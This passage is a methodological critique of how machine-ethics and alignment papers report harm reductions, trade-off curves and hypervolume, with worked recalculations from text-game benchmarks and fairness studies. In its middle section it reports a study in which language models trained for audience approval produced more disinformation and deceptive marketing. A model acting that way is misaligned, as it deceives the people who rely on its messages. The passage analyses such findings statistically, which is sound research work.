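| Percentage-point change | new − old | 8 − 10 = −2 | "Violations fall by 2 percentage points" |
| Relative change | (new − old) / old | −2 / 10 = −20% | "Violations fall by 20%" |
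| Change in a ratio | (new ratio − old ratio) / old ratio | (0.32 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −36% | "Violations per unit of progress fall by 36%" |

The ratios in the last row are violations divided by completion, 8/25 and 10/20. All three headlines are true, but a reader who sees only "36%" may well imagine a much bigger change in behaviour than occurred.

A percentage-point change makes sense only for a measure that is itself a percentage, such as completion. For a harm score, the equivalent is the plain difference, which for CMPS is 1.23 points of harm per episode. On a random-normalised scale, an author can report the change either in points or as a relative change. For example, the 62-point reduction that Mujtaba and colleagues reported for MACHIAVELLI is also a relative fall of 38%.

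The change in the ratio follows from the two relative changes:

1 + change in ratio = (1 + change in harm) / (1 + change in completion)

In the example, harm per unit of progress falls by 36% (0.80 / 1.25 = 0.64). The 36% already accounts for the agent's extra progress, so reporting "36% less harm and 25% more progress" in an abstract would count that progress twice.

### A fall of 39% that became 64%

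Hendrycks and colleagues write that CMPS reduces harm per episode by 64% compared with CALM. Their tables give 3.13 for CALM and 1.90 for CMPS, which allows two calculations:

- (3.13 − 1.90) / 3.13 = 39%
- (3.13 − 1.90) / 1.90 = 65%

The first is the relative fall. The second is how much more harm CALM does than CMPS. Calculated from the less rounded averages in the per-game table, it is 64.8%, or 64% with the decimals cut off. Hendrycks and colleagues appear to have divided by the new value instead of the old one.

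Other figures in the same paper make this explanation more likely. The paper gives the reduction in the most severe kind of harm under Utility Shaping, compared with CMPS, as 34%, but a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 is 26%. The researchers also made CALM's software more efficient, which cut its running time from 5.04 to 3.95 hours. The paper gives this reduction as 28%, but it is 22%. Memory use fell from 9.06 to 2.52 gigabytes, which the paper describes as a reduction of 360%. Memory use cannot fall by more than 100%, and the actual reduction is 72%. The 360% is the old memory use as a percentage of the new.

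A reader could have caught the error in the harm figure without recalculating it. When completion hardly changes, harm and relative immorality (harm divided by completion) must fall by nearly the same percentage. In the paper, completion fell by about 1%, and a table caption correctly gives the fall in relative immorality as 39%. For harm to have fallen by 64%, completion would have had to fall by 41%, since 0.36 / 0.61 is 0.59.

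The mistake of dividing by the new value instead of the old one is easy to miss when the change is small, because a fall of 10% comes out as 11%. The error is much larger for big falls. CMPS with the oracle reduces harm from 3.13 to 0.13, a fall of 96%, but dividing by the new value would give 2,308%. If a reported fall q was calculated this way, the true fall is q / (1 + q), so a reported 64% is a true fall of 39%.

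The correction doesn't change the direction of the result, and 39% less harm is still a substantial gain. But a reader who subtracts 64% from CALM's score will expect CMPS to do 1.13 points of harm per episode, when it actually does 1.90.

### GALAD's 25% and 4%

In their abstract, Ammanabrolu and colleagues say that GALAD reduces the frequency of harmful behaviour by 25% and improves state-of-the-art task performance by 4%. Their main results, which leave out severity, are below. CMPS+ is the version of CMPS whose command generator learned from additional game transcripts.

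| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) | Harm / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |

CMPS is the least harmful of the earlier agents. Harm falls from 1.48 with CMPS to 1.26 with GALAD, a reduction of 15%, not 25%. The 25% matches the last column, where the ratio falls from 0.44 to 0.33. In an appendix, Ammanabrolu and colleagues repeat the comparison with severity included and report a 25.4% reduction in harmful behaviour. Harm in that table falls from 1.98 to 1.66, or 16%, while the ratio falls from 0.59 to 0.44, or 25.4%. The reported percentages therefore very likely describe the ratio.

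Even as a description of the ratio, 25% is slightly too high. Calculating the ratios from the published averages, without rounding them to two decimals, gives a fall of about 23%. Rounding ratios this small loses a lot of precision.

The 4% is also a relative change. GALAD completes 3.76% of the average game and CMPS+ completes 3.62%, so the difference is 0.14 percentage points. In a game worth 100 points, that is one extra point every seven episodes. A reader who took "4%" to mean percentage points would think GALAD had more than doubled the completion rate. The ratio already reflects GALAD's higher completion rate, so reporting the 4% alongside it in the abstract counts some of the progress twice, as in the invented example.

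The two figures also use different baselines. The 25% is relative to CMPS, which had the lowest harm, and the 4% is relative to CMPS+, which had the highest completion. The table's caption does mention "separate next best baselines", but the abstract doesn't, so its readers will naturally picture a single rival that GALAD beats by 25% on one measure and 4% on the other. No such agent exists. With one baseline at a time, the results are:

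| Compared with | Change in harm | Change in completion |
|---|---|---|
| CMPS | −0.22 (−15%) | +0.37 percentage points (+11%) |
| CMPS+ | −0.90 (−42%) | +0.14 percentage points (+4%) |

GALAD dominates both agents on these averages, with less harm and higher completion than either. The problem is how the paper describes this result. Comparing a new agent with the best earlier result on each measure is a demanding test, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues could truthfully have written "42% less harm and 4% more completion than CMPS+", which sounds better than what they wrote.

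The GALAD paper also leaves baselines unnamed when it discusses individual games. It mentions improvements of over 50% in games such as *Ballyhoo* and *Suspect*, and of up to ten times in *Starcross* and *Suspended*. In *Suspect*, GALAD's harm of 2.09 is 53% below that of CMPS+ but 21% above that of CMPS. The only tenfold difference in *Starcross* or *Suspended* is in *Suspended*, where the rule-based NAIL scores 9.77 and GALAD scores 0.93. In *Starcross*, GALAD does slightly more harm than both CMPS and CMPS+.

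The paper also contains a denominator error that has the opposite effect from the one about CMPS. Ammanabrolu and colleagues write that CMPS+ performs harmful actions 31.4% more than CMPS. Dividing the difference by the harm score of CMPS, as is usual, gives 46%, while dividing it by the score of CMPS+ gives 31.5%. They make the same mistake with completion, stating an increase of 6.3% instead of 6.8%. Dividing by the new value exaggerates a fall but understates a rise, so here it makes the increase in harm from the extra transcripts look smaller than it was.

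### How small base rates produce large percentages

A relative change can be correct and still mislead, because it is the absolute change divided by the starting value. An increase of one percentage point is a relative increase of 2% from a starting rate of 50%, but 100% from a starting rate of 1%.

CALM completes 0.39% of the game *Lurking Horror* and CMPS completes 0.90%, a relative gain of 131% but only half a percentage point. In *Sherlock*, completion falls from 4.40% with CALM to 2.30% with CMPS. This is a relative loss of 48%, but in percentage points it is about four times as large as the gain in *Lurking Horror*. Averaging the two relative changes gives a gain of 42%, although average completion over the two games fell by a third. Researchers should therefore average the scores first and then calculate the percentage change.

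In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personas, who chose between pairs of messages. One training method taught the models to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second, called text feedback, also taught them to predict what the audience members thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as made-up facts.

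El and Zou report in their abstract that on social media "a 7.5% engagement boost comes with 188.6% more disinformation". The second figure is for Qwen with text feedback, whose rate of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 3.1 percentage points. They tested on 1,024 articles, so the number of such posts rose from about 17 to about 49. This is a real and worrying change if the detector is right, and it was nearly the same in all three runs of the detector. More than 95% of the posts still passed the check.

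The engagement boost, however, is in percentage points. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the comparisons, and the trained Qwen model won 57.5%, a boost of 7.5 points. This would be 15% as a relative increase, which is how the disinformation figure is reported, while the disinformation increase would be 3.1 percentage points. El and Zou conclude that modest gains in performance come with disproportionate increases in harm, but part of that contrast comes from using different kinds of percentage. Using the same kind would remove this artificial difference, though the figures still wouldn't be fully comparable, because a point of engagement and a point of disinformation aren't worth the same.

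For sales and elections, the abstract also combines figures from different agents. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with the simpler method, whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation comes from Qwen, whose gain in votes was 2.4 points. This resembles GALAD's use of two baselines, except that here the trained agents differ.

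The 14.0% increase is also an example of how few cases a percentage can represent. Misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more pitches in a thousand. In two of the three detector runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The entire increase comes from the third, where the detector flagged 1.76% of pitches before training and 2.73% after.

Llama's disinformation rate on social media, by contrast, fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, even though its posts also became more popular with the audience. Llama's rate after training was still higher than Qwen's, despite Qwen's 188.6% increase. El and Zou report an average increase in social media disinformation of 71.1% across both models and both training methods, but the average rate rose only from 4.72% to 5.23%, a relative increase of 11%. As with the two text games, averaging relative changes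 gives the most weight to the case with the smallest starting value.

They also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Qwen with text feedback again ended at 4.79%, but its starting rate was 2.70%, so the increase was 77% rather than 189%. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so the starting rates presumably differ because it wrote a new set of posts. If so, a chance difference of one percentage point in the starting rate more than halved the reported increase.

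Detector errors also matter more when rates are low. El and Zou checked the detector's disinformation verdicts on 20 social media posts against human judgement, and two were wrong. Twenty posts are too few to show how well the detector works on material where it flags only 2% to 5% of posts. An error rate of three posts per hundred would be as large as the whole increase.

El and Zou make these calculations possible by printing the underlying rates beside the relative changes and giving the results of every run. With the first audience, harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, although they acknowledge that the effect on disinformation and harmful encouragement largely disappears with the second audience. The results reasonably support the general finding that training for popularity can make a model less honest, but the 188.6% figure is a poor guide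 to how often this happens.

### What medical journals ask for

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a drug that halves a patient's risk may lower it from 40% to 20% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. Reports that follow the latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), give the result in each group, the estimated size of the effect and a measure of its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For outcomes that either happen or don't, they give both the absolute and the relative effect.

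*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide that accompanies the checklist, includes an example table from a trial of early treatment for premature babies. Of the babies treated early, 31.9% (429 of 1,344) died or still needed oxygen at their due date, compared with 38.2% (514 of 1,346) of the other babies. The table reports the result as a risk ratio of 0.84 (a relative reduction of 16%) and a difference of 6.3 percentage points, each with its confidence interval. It also includes the raw counts, so readers can check every figure.

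The rule for yes-or-no outcomes fits machine ethics measures such as the share of episodes with any violation or the share of posts with disinformation. For quantities such as harm scores, the usual effect size, according to the guide, is the difference between the two averages. For CMPS, that would be 1.23 points, reported with the averages of 3.13 and 1.90.

Few trial authors follow the advice. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials give both kinds of effect. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found 8% in its own sample, suggests that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it. It argues that the rates in each group plus one effect size, absolute or relative, can give readers enough information. This seems right for machine ethics as well,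 because readers can't recover scores of 3.13 and 1.90 from "39%", though they can calculate the percentage from the scores.

Relative effects are also worth keeping because, according to evidence cited in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, they are on average more consistent than absolute ones. The per-game results for CMPS show why this could be useful. CMPS reduces harm by 9.29 points in *Starcross* and by 0.07 in *Infidel*. CALM only does 0.23 points of harm in *Infidel*, so no method could have reduced it by more than that. The relative reductions of 86% and 30% are a fairer comparison of how well CMPS worked in the two games, while the absolute figures show how much harm it prevented.

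### How readers respond to the two formats

Several experiments have tested whether the format changes what people decide. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, general practitioners imagined being a patient who could take a drug for ten years. 68% said yes when told that the drug would reduce their risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% did when told that it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, although the effect is the same. One question also described the risk of dying and the other the chance of surviving, so the kind of percentage may account for only part of the gap.

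*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment without this problem. A drug lowered mortality by two percentage points but had more side effects than existing drugs. Of the doctors who saw the absolute reduction, 68% agreed that the drug was effective, compared with 94% of those who saw the relative reduction, so the choice of format can influence expert readers too.

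Their own experiment tested what people believe about the underlying numbers. They worked with BBC News on a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the risk by 50%. The other said that about 9 in 100 people who ate mushrooms often received the diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 people who ate few. More than 1,000 readers then answered a survey.

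People who had seen only the 50% figure had to guess the two absolute risks. Their median guesses, 9 and 17 in 100, were close to the true risks, but individual guesses varied widely. For the higher risk, the median error was 11 in 100, compared with zero among people who had read the absolute figures and only had to remember them. Readers rated the absolute version as no less interesting and no harder to understand. About 80% of the participants had a degree, so the general public might do worse. The study also compared people who were guessing with people who were remembering, but the two kinds of headline create the same difference in practice.

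The median guesses were probably good because most adults have some idea of how common memory problems are in old age. Readers of a machine ethics abstract would have even less to base a guess on, since hardly anybody has any idea how much harm an agent does in an episode of *Zork* or how often a language model invents facts in a post.

Stating the starting value and the percentage change isn't quite enough either. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which patients were given this information about a medicine, and only 28% correctly identified its absolute benefit. Printing the values before and after the change spares readers the calculation. The order may also matter. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, reports that people perceive a risk as smaller when they are shown the baseline first and then the change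 than when they are shown other formats.

### The two headlines rewritten

For CMPS, an abstract could say: "Averaged over 25 games, harm fell from 3.13 points per episode with CALM to 1.90 with CMPS, a reduction of 1.23 points (39%). Completion fell from 3.68% to 3.64% of the game, or by 0.04 percentage points."

A report of GALAD's results needs a sentence for each baseline: "Compared with CMPS, the least harmful earlier agent, GALAD reduced the harm score from 1.48 to 1.26 (15%) and raised completion from 3.39% to 3.76% of the game (0.37 percentage points, or 11%). Compared with CMPS+, the earlier agent with the highest completion, GALAD reduced the harm score from 2.16 to 1.26 (42%) and raised completion from 3.62% to 3.76% (0.14 percentage points, or 4%)."

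## Drawing and summarising the trade-off curve

Most interventions have a setting that controls how strict they are, such as the size of the penalty in CMPS or the weight α in test-time shaping. A headline like those in the last section describes only one setting. A trade-off curve plots task score against harm at many settings, so readers can choose the balance they want.

### Measuring a method at several strengths

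The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a range of strengths, from zero (the unmodified agent) to the strongest setting available.
2. Run the agent at each strength on validation data, meaning games or playthroughs reserved for making choices, and record both task score and harm.
3. Remove every setting that another setting dominates. The rest form an estimated Pareto front.
4. Run the remaining settings again on test data that played no part in the selection.
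5. Plot the test results, even if some settings now turn out to be dominated.

Step 4 is easy to skip, but skipping it makes the front look better than it is. Suppose five settings all have a true violation score of 100, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest of the five measurements will be about 95 on average. A researcher who picks that setting and reports the same measurement will report a false improvement of about five units, because the setting would score about 100 on average if it were run again.

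The MACHIAVELLI results probably contain an example. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing, the killing score was 89.93 at α = 0.4, 100.97 at α = 0.5 and 98.89 at α = 0.6. Shaped agents also score fewer points as α rises (16.7, 15.6 and 14.9 on average), so α = 0.4 appears to dominate the other two settings. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the weak curve for killing to a classifier trained on few positive examples. But each agent played only ten times, so the low killing score at α = 0.4 could also be luck, in which case step 3 would have kept the lucky setting.

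Evenly spaced settings can miss the part of the curve where most of the change occurs. Between α = 0 and α = 0.2, points fall from 29.67 to 19.2 and violations from 162.05 to 106.0. About 60% of the total loss in points and over 80% of the total fall in violations occur in this gap, where the published tables have no settings. Measurements at 0.05 and 0.1 would have been more useful than those at 0.5 and 0.6.

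One setting per method is usually not enough to rank two methods. Pan and colleagues' training-time conscience scores more points than shaping at α = 0.5 but also commits more violations, so neither dominates. The difference may exist only because one method ran at a milder setting.

A curve drawn from one method's own settings is also better labelled "undominated settings of this method" than "Pareto front", because the true front covers every agent that anyone could build, and nobody knows where it lies. Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as steering agents along the Pareto front, and no value of α dominates another on points and total violations. But the conscience dominates α = 0.2 on both measures, so that setting isn't on the front once both methods are plotted.

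### Weighted sums and mixtures of agents

A common way to trace a curve is to combine the two measures into one number, optimise it, and repeat with different weights:

value = completion − λ × harm

A larger λ makes harm count for more. Consider three invented agents:

| Agent | Completion (%) | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 8 | 10 − 8λ |
| Middling | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4λ |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 2 |

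None of these agents dominates another. But the middling agent beats the bold one only if λ is above 1.25, and beats the cautious one only if λ is below 0.75. No value of λ meets both conditions, so a researcher who optimises weighted sums will never find the middling agent.

On a plot, each value of λ sets the slope of a straight line. Optimising the weighted sum means sliding that line towards better outcomes until it is about to leave the set of agents. The last agents it touches lie on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. The middling agent lies in a dent behind that edge, so no value of λ selects it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use this argument against fixed weights in language-model training and adjust the weights during training instead.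 Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, prove that if the weights cover all directions densely and the training for each is nearly optimal, the search eventually reaches every outcome that some weighted sum would favour.

Missing the dent matters less when results are averaged over many episodes. Suppose an operator tosses a coin before each episode and runs the bold agent on heads and the cautious one on tails. The average is 6% completion with 4 points of harm, which dominates the middling agent. The operator can reach any point on the straight line between the two agents' results by changing the odds.

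But a mixture is not always an acceptable substitute. If each episode is one patient's treatment, the bold agent treats half the patients. The calculation also works only for averages. If each agent does the same amount of harm in every episode, the mixture's worst-decile mean is 8, twice that of the middling agent. Researchers who care about bad episodes should therefore also look for agents in the dents in the curve.

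The weights also have a practical drawback, because their meaning depends on the units. If a benchmark starts counting a theft as 20 points instead of 2, and rescales all other harms to match, the same λ penalises harm ten times as heavily. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, discuss robots that must balance finishing a task against power use in kilowatt-hours and strain on their motors. They replaced the weights with a limit on how far each objective may change the agent's behaviour in one training step. Those limits don't depend on the reward scale, and varying them also traces out a front. Researchers who use ordinary weights should report them with the units, and test values across several orders of magnitude if it isn't clear in advance where the behaviour will change.

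### A mixture test for the MACHIAVELLI results

A simple test for any new method is to compare it with mixtures of existing agents. If choosing between two of these agents with a weighted coin toss does as well on both measures, the new method hasn't improved the trade-off.

Shaping at α = 0.5 scores 15.6 points. To match this with the conscience (27.65 points) and random play (11.98), an operator would use the conscience in a share p of the episodes, where

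27.65p + 11.98(1 − p) = 15.6,

so p is about 23%. The same shares then give the expected violations:

0.23 × 105.70 + 0.77 × 100 ≈ 101.3

Shaping scores 100.1 on total violations. The paper's ±4.0 for this figure is the spread between agents steered on different attributes, not a margin of error, but a gap of 1.2 units is too small to mean much with ten playthroughs per agent. Shaping therefore does about as well on this measure as a competent agent that is replaced with random play three times out of four. It does better on power-seeking, where it scores 96.4 and the mixed agent scores about 101.

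The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of agents, always using odds that give 15.6 points. "Classifier alone" means shaping at α = 1. In the deception column, the shaped and classifier-only agents are those steered away from deception.

| Agent or mixture | Violations | Power | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, α = 0.5 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 78.9 |
| Conscience 23%, random 77% | 101.3 | 101.5 | 99.6 |
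| Conscience 23%, classifier alone 77% | 97.3 | 92.2 | 72.5 |
| Reward-trained 20%, random 80% | 112.7 | 113.0 | 108.5 |
| Reward-trained 21%, classifier alone 79% | 108.7 | 103.7 | 80.6 |

On deception, shaping beats both mixtures with random play by a wide margin. But the mixture of the conscience and the classifier alone beats shaping in all three columns, including the one for the attribute that shaping targets. If an operator has both agents, switching between them from one episode to the next works better than blending the classifier into every choice of the reward-trained agent.

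An operator who can't retrain can't mix in a conscience, so the relevant rows are the last two. Shaping clearly beats both on violations and power, but on deception it leads the last row by less than two units.

The test assumes that the operator picks the agent before the episode starts, without knowing how it will go, and uses the same odds in every game. The scores must be averages over episodes, so the test doesn't work for worst-decile means or for harm divided by completion. The calculation for deception also assumes that the agents steered on deception score about as many points as the average shaped agent, because the paper doesn't report their points separately. Moving those scores by one standard deviation in either direction wouldn't change the conscience's advantage in the third row, but it could reverse shaping's narrow lead in the last row.

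Few people would want to deploy such a mixture, but it needs no new research, so it sets a minimum that a new method should beat.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Comparing curves by eye is difficult, so many papers reduce each front to one number. One such number is hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, measured from a reference point worse than every result on the front. With two measures, it is an area. Both measures must improve in the same direction, so a researcher would replace harm with harm avoided, for example by subtracting harm from a fixed maximum.

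To calculate the area, sort the n results by task score x, from lowest to highest, and add up rectangles:

HV = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) · (yᵢ − r_y)

Here y is harm avoided, (r_x, r_y) is the reference point, and x₀ equals r_x. Two invented fronts each have two settings, written as (task score, harm avoided). Front A has the balanced settings (9, 11) and (11, 9), and Front B has the more extreme settings (6, 14) and (14, 6).

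| Reference point | Front A | Front B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 × 11 + 2 × 9 = 117 | 6 × 14 + 8 × 6 = 132 |
| (5, 5) | 4 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 32 | 1 × 9 + 8 × 1 = 17 |

B's hypervolume is 13% larger than A's when measured from (0, 0), but A's is 88% larger than B's when measured from (5, 5). The agents are the same in both cases, but each of B's settings is barely better than (5, 5) on one measure, so it dominates only a thin strip from that point.

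The same reversal happens with the MACHIAVELLI results. A natural reference point combines the random agent's 11.98 points with the reward-trained agent's 162.05 violations, since an intervention should do better than both. Measured from there, the conscience's single setting has a hypervolume of 883, and all the shaping settings together have 437. Another choice is the random agent on both measures, at 11.98 points and 100 violations. The conscience then scores zero, because it commits more violations than random play, while shaping scores 5.6. Both reference points are defensible, so if a paper reports only one hypervolume, its choice of reference point in effect decides which method ranks higher.

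Hypervolume also never falls when a researcher adds another setting. A method measured at eight settings therefore has an advantage over one measured at three, even if the underlying curves are identical. Researchers should measure each method at the same number of settings, and state and explain their reference point. Recalculating hypervolume from a second plausible reference point shows whether the ranking depends on that choice.

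### How alignment papers report their fronts

Research on training language models for several goals at once regularly uses hypervolume, but reports it unevenly. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steer a model as it writes, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They treat the objectives as players in a game, each offering the language model incentives. Their method reaches a hypervolume of 261.26, compared with 114.05 for the best of three earlier methods. They define hypervolume using a reference point but don't give its value alongside the definition or the experimental details. Without that value, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from better answers rather than the position of the reference point.

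The scale of the numbers depends on the reward models too. In a second experiment, with three objectives and different reward models, the hypervolumes are 7.26 for the new method and 7.17 for an earlier one, so comparing 7.26 with 261.26 would be meaningless. The two totals are close, but the methods differ more on individual trade-offs. The new method's hypervolume is 0.66 higher (about 42%) for helpfulness and humour, and 0.28 lower for harmlessness and humour. Chen and colleagues publish this breakdown and discuss the weaker result, which is more useful than the total to someone choosing a method.

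They also describe the increase from 114.05 to 261.26 as more than 200%. The new value is 229% of the old, so the increase is 129%. Their front omits running time, although they report it elsewhere. The method takes 67 seconds per prompt, three times as long as the earlier method whose reward models it reuses.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) describe the scale more clearly in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. They train several versions of a model together to maximise their joint hypervolume, with each objective running from 0 to 1 and the reference point at zero. The scale still depends on a choice, because an adjustable constant sets how poor a raw score must be to count as zero. In their evaluation they plot fronts instead of reporting hypervolumes. Each point shows how one version of the model did on one cluster of similar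 prompts, taken from a set of 200. A version that does very well on an easy cluster can therefore put a point on the front that no version reaches over all the prompts. A front for choosing between agents should plot each agent's average over the whole test set.

Lu and colleagues use hypervolume during training, but they also don't give the reference point's value in the main text. Their tables report the average over all points on each front. For one training algorithm, the average accuracy is 0.850 with their method and 0.832 with fixed weights. They warn that a better average doesn't guarantee a better front. Suppose a front consists of the single setting (10, 10), with higher being better on both measures. Adding the setting (14, 2) improves the front by giving users another option, but it lowers the average on the second measure from 10 to 6.

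Some of their fronts shrink to a single point because nearly every version of the model gets almost full marks for clarity. This is the ceiling effect again, so the test can't show a trade-off between those two measures.

Chance can also inflate a front during training. Li and colleagues train agents to use tools such as search engines, which occasionally fail or produce a lucky jump on one measure. They smooth the gain in hypervolume over successive training steps so that a single fluke doesn't have too much influence on training. In an evaluation, measuring the final front again on fresh data also guards against flukes.

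### A large test in algorithmic fairness

The best example of comparing methods by their curves is from algorithmic fairness, where the task measure is usually accuracy and the ethical measure is a gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained and tested 11,000 models to see whether years of increasingly elaborate methods had improved on a simple one.

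They used equalized odds as their fairness criterion. A model that predicts who has a high income satisfies equalized odds if, in every group, it correctly identifies the same share of high earners and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else. In practice, a researcher allows some slack r, so that neither rate may differ by more than r between any two groups. With r = 0.1, a model that identifies 80% of the high earners in one group must identify at least 70% in every other group.

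The simple method is postprocessing, which Hardt and two co-authors proposed for this criterion in 2016. It takes the scores that the trained model gives people and picks a separate cut-off for each group, making accuracy as high as possible within the permitted gap without changing the model. Later methods change the data before training (preprocessing) or the training itself (inprocessing). Hundreds of papers had reported improvements over postprocessing.

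Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in such comparisons. The methods often start from different base models, so a new method may do better because its base model is more accurate, not because it handles fairness better. Researchers also compare methods at different levels of fairness. They usually ran postprocessing with a gap of zero, whereas most other methods leave a small gap. If a new method is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.05 and postprocessing is 79% accurate with no gap, the extra point of accuracy could come from the new method, its base model or the looser limit.

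They corrected the second error by writing a program that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap, which gives postprocessing a whole curve instead of one point. They corrected the first by inventing unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness, keeps its scores, and picks the cut-offs that maximise accuracy with no limit on the gap. This shows how accurate the scores are without the fairness constraint. A researcher can then postprocess the same scores to the original model's gap and compare both methods on the same base at the same level of fairness.

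For their main tests, they used five sets of US census data with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. The models had to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, changes of address or employment, with race as the protected attribute. Four ordinary types of model and five fairness methods gave 20 pairings, including the ordinary models on their own. They trained 50 models per pairing with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 per data set. They repeated the census tests with two racial groups instead of four and added a smaller medical survey, making 11 scenarios.

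In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and selected the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They postprocessed this model for permitted gaps in steps of 0.01, then measured everything on separate test data. In all 11 scenarios, that model's curve matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

Training for fairness may still have been useful. On three of the five census data sets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that in these cases the method had produced more accurate scores to begin with. They suggest that longer computing time may be one reason, since some fairness methods take at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. On the income data, fairness-trained and ordinary models overlap after unprocessing, so chance may also have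 influenced which model was most accurate. It therefore makes sense to choose the best scores, whichever method produced them, and adjust the cut-offs afterwards.

Theory also supports the finding. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, postprocessing them is close to the best way to satisfy equalized odds. Other researchers have constructed cases where this fails, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern methods get close to the best possible scores on data of this kind.

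The study covers only tabular data, not images or free text, and only one family of fairness criteria. It tests only five fairness methods, partly because few of the many published methods have usable code. Postprocessing also requires knowing which group a person belongs to when the decision is made, and that information may be unavailable or unlawful to use. Matching other methods is also a weaker result than beating them, particularly in the medical survey, where the small sample makes the confidence intervals wide.

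In the two-group tests, the most accurate model on two of the five census sets had a gap below 0.01 without any fairness constraint, so there was almost no gap to correct. Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two-group versions to compare fairness methods.

Their plots are also a good model for showing uncertainty. They used bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the test data with replacement and recalculating the result for each. A shaded band around the curve shows the middle 95% of results. For text games, a researcher could resample whole games or playthroughs and recalculate both measures for every setting. It would also help to report how often each setting stays on the front, because one that does so in 55% of the samples deserves less trust than one that does so in 99%.

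Straight lines between points on such a plot imply that an operator can mix neighbouring settings. If that isn't possible, a staircase is more accurate, because it shows only measured levels. Hypervolume uses the staircase, so a plot with straight lines will seem to enclose a larger area than the reported hypervolume.

### The same base agent for both methods

In machine ethics, test-time shaping resembles postprocessing and the training-time conscience resembles inprocessing. The fairness result doesn't show that shaping should win, because a game is not a single prediction. An agent's choices determine which scenes it meets later, and the theory behind postprocessing doesn't cover this. But the point about unequal base models applies directly. Mujtaba and colleagues also applied their shaping to the conscience agents, which allows a comparison:

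| α | Reward-trained: points | Reward-trained: violations | Conscience: points | Conscience: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.67 | 162.05 | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 18.3 | 104.0 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 16.3 | 103.0 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 14.8 | 99.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 13.3 | 96.4 |

The two unshaped agents differ by 56 violations. At α = 0.2 the difference is 2, and from α = 0.4 onwards the operator's choice of starting agent makes almost no difference.

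In the conscience columns, the starting agent already behaves fairly well. The first bit of shaping, at α = 0.2, lowers its score by 9.35 points, or a third, while violations fall by only 1.7. Shaping that targets deception doesn't improve the deception score (98.38 before and 98.43 after). Like the experiment with reversed classifiers, these results suggest that when the starting agent is the reward-trained one, much of the fall in violations comes from disrupted play, possibly caused by a different rule for selecting actions.

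### Comparing at equal score or equal harm

Readers often want to know which of two methods is better without studying a whole curve. They can find out with a matched comparison, which holds one measure equal and compares the methods on the other. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte compared ways of steering a language model at equal coherence.

Matching on harm means comparing the conscience, which has 105.70 violations, with a shaping setting that has the same number. No setting matches exactly, but α = 0.2 has 106.0 violations and α = 0.4 has 101.8, so a mixture of 93% of the first and 7% of the second gives 105.7 violations and about 19.0 points. The conscience scores 27.65 points at the same level of harm. This comparison is much easier to interpret than the one with α = 0.5, where both measures differ.

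Agents can also be matched on score and compared on violations. Three agents score about 13 points: the oracle (13.1), shaping at α = 0.8 (13.0) and LLaMA 2 7B with the ordinary prompt (12.84). Their violation scores are 82.3, 96.4 and 103.6, respectively. At this level of play, perfect labels would prevent about 14 more units of violations than the classifiers do. But all three agents barely beat random play, so the comparison may not hold for skilled players.

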